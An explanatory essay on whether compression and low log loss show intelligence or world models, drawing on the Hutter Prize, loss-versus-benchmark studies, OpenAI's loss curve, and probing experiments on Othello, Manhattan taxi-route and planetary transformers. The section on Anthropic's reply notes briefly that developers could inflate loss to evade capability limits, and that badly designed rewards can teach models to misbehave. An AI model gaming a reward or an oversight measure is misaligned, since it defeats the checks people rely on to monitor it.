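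A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently failed on facts that appeared fewer than 508 times, however long it trained. A two-part code with an adjustable model size would store such facts after far fewer appearances. A birth date within a given century takes about 15 bits to state and can save up to 15 bits each time it appears, so storing it shortens the total code after about two appearances. The threshold is high because the network's size is fixed. Earlier research that Pan and colleagues cite found that language models can store up to 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, this model has room for about 36 bits per person, and the people who appear most often take up more than their share.

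The pattern was similar on real text. Pan and colleagues trained models on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity. Larger models could answer questions about less popular facts that smaller models got wrong. Popularity was only a stand-in for how often each fact appeared in the training text.

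## Compression benchmarks and the record of falling loss

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, models with a lower loss knew rarer facts. Other researchers have made the stronger claim that how far a program can compress ordinary text measures its intelligence. Contests and published loss figures make it possible to compare compression with intelligence.

### Text compression as a test of intelligence

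Matt Mahoney's *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) bases its argument on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose a program can calculate the probability of every possible conversation between people. To answer a question, for each possible answer it takes the probability of the question followed by that answer and divides it by the probability of the question alone. It then draws an answer from the resulting distribution. The judge can't tell these answers from a person's because they have the same distribution. Relative entropy is never negative, so no other program could compress conversations better than this one on average.

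Mahoney argued that compressing text optimally is harder than passing the imitation game. A machine can fool the judge by always giving the most likely answer, even though people vary theirs. A compressor that predicted this way would assign every other answer a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite the first time someone gave one.

The argument is exact only for a perfect model. Like Li and Teng's predictor, a nearly perfect model could still fail in one rare kind of conversation, and the judge might choose that kind.

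### The Hutter Prize

In 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter started a contest based on this idea. Its current version asks for lossless compression of enwik9, a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia. An entry's size is the compressed file plus the decompressor. The program has to run in under 50 hours on a single processor core, with less than 10 GB of memory. Anyone who beats the record by at least 1% receives the same percentage of €500,000. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists these results:

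| Date | Program | Total size in bytes | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 (baseline) | phda9 | 116,673,681 | 0.933 |
| May 2021 | starlit | 115,352,938 | 0.923 |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 0.913 |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 0.901 |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.886 |

As of April 2026, the latest award had gone to Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll for fx2-cmix. Five years of work had reduced the total by 5%.

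The record of 0.886 bits is well below the 1.2 to 1.3 bits per character that the guessing and gambling experiments measured for people, yet none of these programs can hold a conversation. This doesn't refute Mahoney, because the texts differ. Wikipedia's files contain a lot of markup and many formulaic articles, and by the end of the file a compressor has processed nearly a gigabyte of such text. But a figure measured on people reading one book can't be used as the threshold for human-level performance on another text.

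The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* explains why the contest's organisers expect compression to require understanding. They remove twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about HTML and XML, two languages for marking up documents. A reader with no English could still guess that "HTML" and "XML" belong before "documents", since the words appear together earlier. A reader who knows English can also fill in "represented", and can tell from the list that follows that there are "two" types of reference. Filling in "attribute" takes an expert in markup languages. The organisers conclude that if a program can restore missing words as well as a person can, it should count as understanding the text equally well.

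Each of these kinds of knowledge would save bits, but a large enough table of guesses like MacKay's would too, so the organisers' conclusion is only about outputs.

### Why language models can't win

Language models are far ahead on raw compression. In 2023 Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B to compress enwik9 to 8.3% of its size, or 83 MB, though the model had seen Wikipedia in training. They also used it to compress photographs and recorded speech, which they cut into pieces of about 2,000 bytes and converted to text characters. Chinchilla reduced the photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, an image format. It reduced the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, an audio format. Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, so it had to learn many of the regularities in each piece from the earlier bytes in that piece. Much smaller transformers that Delétang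 and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia made the photographs and speech larger.

None of these figures include the weights. At two bytes each, Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 GB. Each test set was about 1 GB, so the full description was about 140 times as long as the raw data. With a larger collection, the weights would add less per byte of data, as in Greene's calculation, but the prize uses a fixed one-gigabyte file. A network with 111 million one-byte weights would be as large as the whole record entry, even without the compressed text.

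The Hutter Prize's organisers count the decompressor towards the total size because a network trained on the whole internet may have stored the test file. They don't think a secret test set would solve this, since nobody could be sure it had stayed secret.

An entrant can avoid sending weights by using a prequential code, in which the network starts untrained and learns from enwik9 as it goes. The organisers say that huge transformers have reached the shortest code lengths on enwik9 this way, but too slowly to qualify. In the 50 hours allowed, a processor core that performs 100 billion operations a second can do 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and enwik9 has about 250 million tokens if a token covers four bytes. The core therefore has time for one pass with a network of roughly 12 million weights, and Chinchilla has nearly 6,000 times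 as many.

The prize measures how much a modest computer can learn from one gigabyte, while Chinchilla's 8.3% mostly reflects what the model had already learned from a far larger collection.

### Compression and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested the link between compression and ability in about thirty public language models. They measured each model's bits per character on recent web pages, computer code and mathematical papers, then compared these rates with its average scores on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. In each area, scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

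A straight line can't hold over the whole range, because a multiple-choice score starts at the level of guessing and stops at 100%. The relation is also much looser for single questions. Suppose two models each give the correct answer a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.74 bits. The first spreads the other 0.7 thinly over many wrong answers, and the second puts 0.4 on a single wrong answer. If each gives its most likely answer, the first is right and the second is wrong, but averaging over many questions hides such differences.

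Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, later tested 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which work through a problem in writing before answering. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model (the model after pretraining) on text from after its training data ended, adjusting for differences between tokenizers. Ivanov measured ability by the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

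A linear formula based on the loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in the scores. Among models with equal loss, and therefore equal compression, the score rose by 6.9 points for each year of later release. That is about 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained over the period (the 95% confidence interval is 35% to 75%). Ivanov got nearly the same result whether the test text was code, web pages or a miscellaneous mix. The release date stands for everything that improved outside pretraining, such as training on reasoning after pretraining. Most of Huang and colleagues' models predated that kind of training.

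### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI developers use the measure to pace their work. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, summarises the proposal. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on loss, and each would cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

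Loss on OpenAI's own codebase was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it had fallen to about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models were producing strong results in mathematics. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that these figures use natural logarithms, so the unit is nats per token. GPT-4's 0.91 nats is 1.31 bits, or a perplexity of 2.5, and 0.76 nats is 1.10 bits, or a perplexity of 2.1. English prose takes more, about 3.7 bits per token, because it is less predictable than code.

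Over a file of 1,000 tokens, a fall of 0.15 nats per token comes to 150 nats, or 216 bits, so the later model gives the whole file a probability about 10⁶⁵ times as high. We can't tell what fraction of GPT-4's avoidable loss this removed, because nobody knows the entropy of the code. The fraction would be about half if the entropy were 0.6 nats per token, and about a quarter if it were 0.3.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted one straight line to the losses up to February 2026 and another to later losses, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 nats a year on the first line and by 0.156 on the second, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend,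 and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

The acceleration may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research at once and use the computing power that had built up. On this account, the slope after February 2026 partly makes up for the flat stretch before it.

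### Can the curve be trusted?

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is concerned that the curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900 nats. If the tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.9 nats per token. If a new tokenizer uses longer tokens and splits the file into only 900, the loss per token rises to 1.0 nats, although the compressed file is the same length. A switch to longer tokens could therefore hide a real improvement and might explain some of the flat stretch. Measuring loss in bits per byte would avoid this problem.

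Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits the held-out data set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

The training data matter too. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it is no better at learning from a given text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of data and training methods in small models. They combined each year's published training methods with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models on simple benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed data set. Newer data improved the models by the same amount as 12 times more computation, and newer methods by the same amount as 3.7 times more.

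Ivanov's similar results on code and web text make it less likely that a growing share of code explains the whole curve, but those results come from other developers' models. Measuring each kind of text separately would be a better check, because average loss can fall after a large gain on one kind while the others barely change. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that a single held-out set usually mixes many kinds of text, and their benchmark measures a model's fit to 546 of them.

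### Equal loss, unequal ability

Mowshowitz observes that the curve, even if accurate, shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The acceleration came specifically from OpenAI's models, according to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, so those models improved faster even though their loss on this curve barely changed.

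Kaplan's reply compares the losses OpenAI published with scores on Anthropic's own version of the index. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports these figures:

| Model | Loss of base model, nats per token | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

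GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 compresses better than o3 and scores 12 points lower, so a limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. The same thing happened at Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. (Anthropic's losses look much lower than OpenAI's only because each company uses its own data and units.)

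In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend at that point. METR researchers have suggested that this may be because models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model that uses long written solutions well can score well even if its base model is mediocre. If that skill improved more slowly while pretraining improved faster, the scores could have kept rising at a steady rate.

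Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees a problem with using it as a basis for limits. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A model must get many things right to reach a low loss on varied text, but its loss can be high for reasons that hardly affect its usefulness. In Ivanov's example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable.

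Developers could exploit this. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or training partly on another objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by raising it. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

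### What the correlation implies about structure

Loss and benchmark scores both depend only on a model's outputs, so even a strong correlation between them is evidence only about the weakest sense of "represent". The correlation also doesn't show that better compression causes higher scores. Larger networks, more data and more computation could improve both, and neither Huang and colleagues nor Ivanov varied one factor while holding everything else fixed.

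The correlation also comes only from large neural networks trained on broad collections of text. Programs like fx2-cmix compress Wikipedia well by combining many specialised predictors, but the data give no reason to expect them to answer exam questions as well as a language model with a similar compression rate. Whether a system with low loss is also capable seems to depend partly on how it achieves that loss.

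Within that family, though, the correlation is evidence that models lower their loss by more than storing text and learning shallow habits of spelling and phrasing. If they did only that, we would not expect the improvement to carry over to new text and mathematics problems. Ivanov's test text was newer than the models' training data, so they could not have stored it. Either at least some of the regularities that save bits also help solve problems, or compression and problem solving improve together for some other reason. The correlation makes it more plausible that the networks contain reusable parts, but it doesn't show what those parts are or whether they correspond to anything in the process that produced the text.

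The gap between GPT-4o and o3 has two possible explanations. Raschka thinks pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it. If so, GPT-4o's base model may already have contained most of what o3 needed, and benchmarks understated it. But reinforcement learning might instead have built abilities that the base model lacked. The published losses and scores are compatible with both explanations. To choose between them, researchers would have to examine the networks' internal workings, which can differ even when the loss is equal.

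## What accurate prediction forces a system to represent

Premise 3 is that exploiting regularities as well as possible requires representing the process that generates the data. For a predictor whose forecasts are exactly right, we can prove a weaker result about how much information its internal state must contain.

### The minimal requirement

In the town where it rains exactly every fourth day, tomorrow is either certain to be wet or certain to be dry. A predictor that keeps only its current state still needs four states, one for each possible number of dry days since the last rain. The right forecast for tomorrow is the same after one dry day as after two. But if the predictor were in the same state in both cases, it would also be in the same state after one more dry day, and it would give the same forecast even though rain follows in only one of the cases.

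The general proof works the same way. Suppose a predictor computes each new state from its previous state and the latest item of data. If two histories lead to the same state, the predictor will make the same forecasts after both, whatever data follows, and so give every continuation the same probability. If those forecasts are right, each continuation really is equally likely after either history. So an accurate predictor must be in different states after two histories that give different probabilities to what comes next.

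*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) puts two histories in the same "causal state" if every possible future has the same probability after either one. The paper proves that no smaller set of states allows accurate prediction. According to *What Is a Macrostate?*, any other fully predictive grouping of histories must subdivide the causal states, except in cases with probability zero. An accurate predictor's state may therefore contain more information than the causal state, such as the year, but not less. Despite their name, causal states depend only on the probabilities of the data, not on what causes the data.

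The requirement places almost no constraint on a transformer, because at every step the network can look back at all the earlier tokens. In the town, it could check afresh each day whether the last three days were dry. The vector of numbers it computes for each day would then need to contain only tomorrow's forecast. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that next-token training alone doesn't guarantee that these vectors summarise the past. They add a second objective, making each vector predictable from the previous vector and the latest token. If training achieves both objectives perfectly, each vector must contain everything in the past that bears on the future. But in models with 1.3 billion parameters, the extra objective raised perplexity on web text slightly, from 10.5 to 10.8, so the ordinary model was better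 by log loss alone.

Ordinary training can still produce such summaries. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers trained on data from processes with hidden states. A linear formula could recover the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state from the networks' internal vectors. The recovered probabilities contained information about the entire future, not just the next token. These networks represent the process in the second of the three senses, since their internal state carries information about it.

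### Mechanisms that no forecaster can tell apart

Suppose one machine tosses a hidden fair coin every second and prints 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Another tosses two hidden fair coins every second and prints 1 if exactly one lands heads (an operation called XOR) and 0 otherwise. Two of the four equally likely results give a 1, so the second machine also prints 1 half the time, and earlier tosses don't affect later ones on either machine. Any string of n bits therefore has probability 2^(−n) on both. The best forecaster loses 1 bit per symbol on each machine, needs only one state, and can't tell the machines apart however much data and computation it has.

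The machines nevertheless work differently. If someone glued one coin heads up in each machine, the one-coin machine would print 1 forever, while the other would keep printing random bits. The printed record contains no information about this difference, so a system trained only on the record cannot learn it, whatever the training objective.

The same thing can happen when there is something to learn. In one process, a chance of rain is picked once, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each day is then wet with that chance, and days don't affect each other. In the other process, the weather comes from an urn that starts with one ball marked "wet" and one marked "dry". Each day someone draws a ball and returns it with another of the same kind, so every wet day makes later rain more likely. Yet every possible record of wet and dry days has the same probability under both processes,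 and Laplace's rule gives the exact forecast for both. As we have seen, a program can compute that forecast either with a mixture or by counting.

### Lookup tables and their size

MacKay's table of an English speaker's guesses is an extreme case of right outputs from the wrong kind of mechanism. The philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine for conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. At each turn, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. Block used this machine to argue that intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. If the list also included probabilities, it could forecast the conversations perfectly without containing anything like a grammar.

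Block estimated that the list would have about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe, and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. That reply suits an argument about what the word "intelligence" means, but the list's size matters for premise 4 because that premise concerns real systems.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a machine could converse by looking up its replies in a stored list of conversations. Speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, so the number of possible conversations doubles roughly every 0.06 seconds. Even if every Planck volume in the universe, a volume far smaller than an atom, could store one bit, the list would cover only 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times as old would add less than a second. Signals also need time to cross the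 store, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds.

A lookup table would be just as impractical for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ contexts of 20 tokens, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of those contexts are gibberish, and a table could leave them out. At 3.7 bits per token, the number of likely contexts is about 2⁷⁴, or 2 × 10²². That is still more than ten billion times the number of bits in Chinchilla's weights, and at 100 tokens the number of likely contexts exceeds 10¹¹¹. A model that predicts well after long passages it has never seen must therefore use something that applies to many contexts at once.

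A system can predict accurately without representing the true rule. Programs for the one-coin and two-coin machines are both a few lines long, so a size limit doesn't determine which one a system learns. Block also suggested that a much smaller table combined with some conversational tricks might do as well as most people.

A compact rule can be wrong and still nearly always work. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until all the columns are full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of one in seven contains no information about the board. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, it still predicts a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which allows exactly the legal moves in every position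 also generates exactly the legal games. This predictor comes very close to that standard without capturing the structure of the game.

### Boards inside Othello networks

When log loss doesn't determine what a network must represent, experiments on the trained network can show what it does represent. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues published an early example with Othello, a game played on an 8-by-8 board. They trained transformers on lists of moves, in which each token names the square where a player placed a piece. The networks never received the board, but they learned to predict legal moves.

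To find out whether the networks tracked the board, the researchers used probes, which are small models trained to read facts from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover the position of the pieces. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the result depends on how the board is described, since probes for whether a piece belongs to the player about to move gave different results from probes for whether it is black or white. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, which is representation in the second sense, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, Li's group also changed the internal activity.

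The training games matter too. Vafa and colleagues tested two of Li's networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Different openings can lead to the same board, and so to the same legal moves, but the championship network usually failed to treat such openings alike. It also failed immediately when the testers forced it to make unexpected moves. The network trained on synthetic games did well on both tests, although earlier tests using legal moves and probes had shown little difference between the two.

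In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for reusable parts differently, by training networks on one task and then fine-tuning them on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the underlying state, which in Othello is the board. A network that uses the board as a reusable part should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71.

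Networks fine-tuned to reproduce the board often produced boards that had errors but allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks seem to group boards by which moves are legal. This is what we would expect of a transformer under the minimal requirement, since it has to get only the next move right and can work out later ones from the transcript. In a simpler test, where a marker moved along a line of five positions, networks that carry a running state did better than the transformer. The best, an LSTM, scored 0.78, and the transformer scored 0.48.

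### A street map from taxi rides

For the main experiment in their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues encoded Manhattan's street network as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". One set of routes contained only shortest paths, another allowed for varying traffic, and the third contained random walks. They trained transformers on each set to predict the next direction.

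| Training routes | Legal next turns | Current intersection found by a probe | Same continuations accepted (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 74% |

The 100% figures are rounded. The fourth column compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Both routes have the same legal continuations, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same ones after each. For the detours, the testers replaced some of the model's chosen turns with random legal ones.

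Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that best fitted 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk model. It had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the street map.

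The failures after detours are consistent with the theorem about accurate predictors. Shortest paths never include a wrong turn, so log loss on those routes doesn't depend on what a model predicts after one. A model can therefore predict its training data very well and still have no usable map for other journeys. Random walks include many more kinds of route, which may be why the model trained on them did so much better.

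Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) replied directly in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the random-walk model's internal activity and found an accurate map. From this activity, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model uses this information, they interrupted a ride and replaced the internal pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for another one near the goal. In 93% of 200 trials, the model's next move was the one that reached the goal from the new intersection. With random replacement patterns, this happened in 8%.

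The model also represents the streets, though less perfectly. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's pattern and then gave the model a legal move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of streets. Since the same patterns guide the model on many different rides, this is good evidence of a reusable part, which is representation in the third sense.

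They attribute the impossible streets to the model losing track of its position. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's internal space, so their patterns overlap. Late in a long ride and far from the destination, the signal for the true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can dominate. They inspected 146 pairs of routes from the continuation test. The model had correctly located both routes at the shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. Strengthening the correct position signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. It also helped with detours, but many rides still failed.

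The map also groups intersections that allow the same turns, much as the Othello networks group boards. It still has separate patterns for individual intersections, and the grouping makes some errors harmless because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one. The grouping in Othello is therefore weaker evidence against an internal board than it first appears.

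The reply doesn't apply to the models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other. The probe figures of 91% and 92% in the table are averages over examples, not shares of intersections reliably identified. These models did represent the direction to the destination in a usable form. All three models almost always predict a legal turn, but only the one trained on random walks has an accurate map.

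Training length and the objective also matter. Teoh and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on the random walks for six passes instead of one, and 85% of its routes were valid with 75% detours. Adding their objective raised this to 95%, as did training the model to predict several tokens at once. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens also helps with detours after training on shortest paths.

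### Kepler or Newton

In the main experiment of a 2025 paper by Vafa and colleagues, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in positions. Kepler's ellipses would be enough for this accuracy, so the researchers tested whether the model had also learned something like Newton's law of gravitation. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for formulas that fitted its force predictions.

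The predicted forces were inaccurate, and each of five samples of solar systems gave a different nonsensical formula. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law every time.

Part of this test requires information that can't be learned from orbits. Gravity accelerates light and heavy planets equally, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. The force on the planet, however, is proportional to its mass. A system could therefore predict orbits perfectly without representing the planet's mass, but it could not then calculate the force. This doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, and the model's poor results on other new tasks also suggest that it had not learned general-purpose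 mechanics.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced some of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise to the training inputs to make long predictions stable, and simulated single planets around a sun of fixed mass. They then varied how many past positions the transformer could see.

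When a network was given only the last two positions, a linear probe could recover the gravitational force from its activations with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect, and the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. When a network was given the last 100 positions, the R² was 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian networks predicted better because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise.

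The minimal requirement doesn't favour either representation. If the sun's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its elliptical orbit and where it is on that orbit, and vice versa. An accurate predictor's state must carry this information but can encode it either way. In this experiment, choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would have meant choosing ellipses over forces, although the simulation that produced the data used forces. Liu and colleagues read information out of the networks but didn't intervene on it, so their results establish representation in the second sense but not the third.

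### What training discards

A state can satisfy the minimal requirement and still contain a lot of useless detail, though training may remove some of it. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured how much information language models' internal vectors carry about the text so far and about the text that follows. They used 10,000 samples of web text and copies of OLMo2 7B that its developers had published from throughout its training.

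Early in training, the vectors gained information about the text that follows. As the loss levelled off, they lost information about the current token but kept what they had about the next one. Conklin and colleagues interpret this as lossy compression, like JPEG's, in which the model discards what doesn't help prediction. But when they measured runs of three or four tokens instead of single tokens, information about the following text fell too, so the model did not cleanly separate useful detail from useless detail.

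The discarding isn't automatic either. A 1-billion-parameter version of the model went through the early phase but then slowly moved away from efficient compression. The measurements also cover contexts of at most four tokens, so they can't show what happens to information about a plot or an argument.

Across 47 open-weight models, those that held more information about the next token per bit of information about the current token tended to score higher on benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. Benchmark scores correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with how much information the models held about which of two answers people prefer. These results concern only the second sense of "represent". The same amount of information could come from a general rule or from many separate habits, and distinguishing them requires interventions like those on the Manhattan model.

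## When likelihood, sample quality and learned features come apart

The Manhattan models almost always predicted a legal turn, but only one of them had an accurate map. Researchers have built more extreme cases, in which a model has an excellent log loss but produces garbage or has internal features of little use for other tasks.

### A good model that produces noise

An image model gives a probability to every possible picture. Its log loss on new photographs measures how well it would compress them, and drawing samples from it produces new pictures. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show that these two kinds of quality are largely independent. In an example they credit to van den Oord and Dambre, an excellent model p is mixed with a model q that produces only white noise:

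m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x).

Of the pictures drawn from m, 99% are noise. But p has a weight of 1% in m, so by the earlier bound for mixtures, m's loss on any picture exceeds p's by at most log 100, which is 4.61 nats or 6.64 bits. This difference is small for the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10, on which the losses of two models can differ by thousands of nats per picture. Over 1,024 pixels, 4.61 nats is 0.0045 nats per pixel.

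A model that stores its training photographs and replays them with imperceptible noise has the opposite problem. Its samples look real, but its loss on new photographs is very high because it gives them almost no probability. Using this model as q in the mixture brings the loss down to at most 4.61 nats above p's, and the samples still look real at least 99% of the time.

Log loss counts every bit equally, whatever it describes. The choice between the good model and the noise happens once per picture, so it can add only a few bits. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, which take 9,216 bits at 3 bits each. Telling a perfect forecaster which of ten categories the photograph belongs to would save at most 3.32 bits on average, under 0.04% of the total. Nearly all the rest is pixel detail, some of it effectively random.

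Log loss also depends only on the probabilities the model gives to pictures that occur, not on the pictures it generates. Giving a real picture almost no probability can increase the loss enormously, while spreading spare probability over nonsense adds little. Theis and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to data that lie in separate clusters. Minimising log loss gives a wide curve that also covers the empty space between the clusters. Two other measures of fit give a curve that matches one cluster and misses the rest.

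The fault in the mixture matters less once the model is given some real data. Suppose we mix a language model that has a loss of 3.7 bits per token with a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens, which has a loss of 15.6, and give the guess 99% of the weight. One typical token of real text multiplies the odds in favour of the language model by about 3,800, raising them from 1:99 to about 39:1. A prompt of a few words therefore almost eliminates the noise. Theis and colleagues make the same point about classifying images and filling in missing pixels.

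Drawing several samples and keeping the best, called best-of-N sampling, also helps. With 300 pictures from the mixture, there is a 95% chance that at least one comes from the good model. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that, for language models, the method's success depends on how often a response drawn from the data is at least N times as likely under the true distribution as under the model. If p is the true distribution and the mixture is the model, this never happens for N above 100.

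Two models with the same average log loss can differ greatly in how often they produce a good response. Suppose one model gives every good response a probability about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times too low. Another gives 99% of good responses exactly the right probability but loses 1,000 extra nats on the other 1%. Both lose 10 extra nats on average, but in 1,000 attempts the second will usually produce a good response and the first usually won't. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that this kind of coverage, the ability to produce a good response within a given number of attempts, could get worse during training while relative entropy improved. They also prove that training on log loss tends to produce good coverage, often well before relative entropy becomes small. The difference between coverage and average loss may partly explain why loss and benchmark scores can diverge.

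### Codes that carry no information

A variational autoencoder has two networks. The encoder turns each picture x into a code z, with some randomness, and the decoder gives probabilities for the picture given z. Its designers hope that z will represent what matters about the picture, such as which digit it shows.

Training minimises the sum of two quantities. The distortion D is the decoder's average log loss on the picture once it has the code. The rate R is the average relative entropy between the encoder's distribution over codes for a given picture and a common distribution that is the same for all pictures. It measures how much sending the code adds to the message. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, start from the inequalities

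H − D ≤ I ≤ R,

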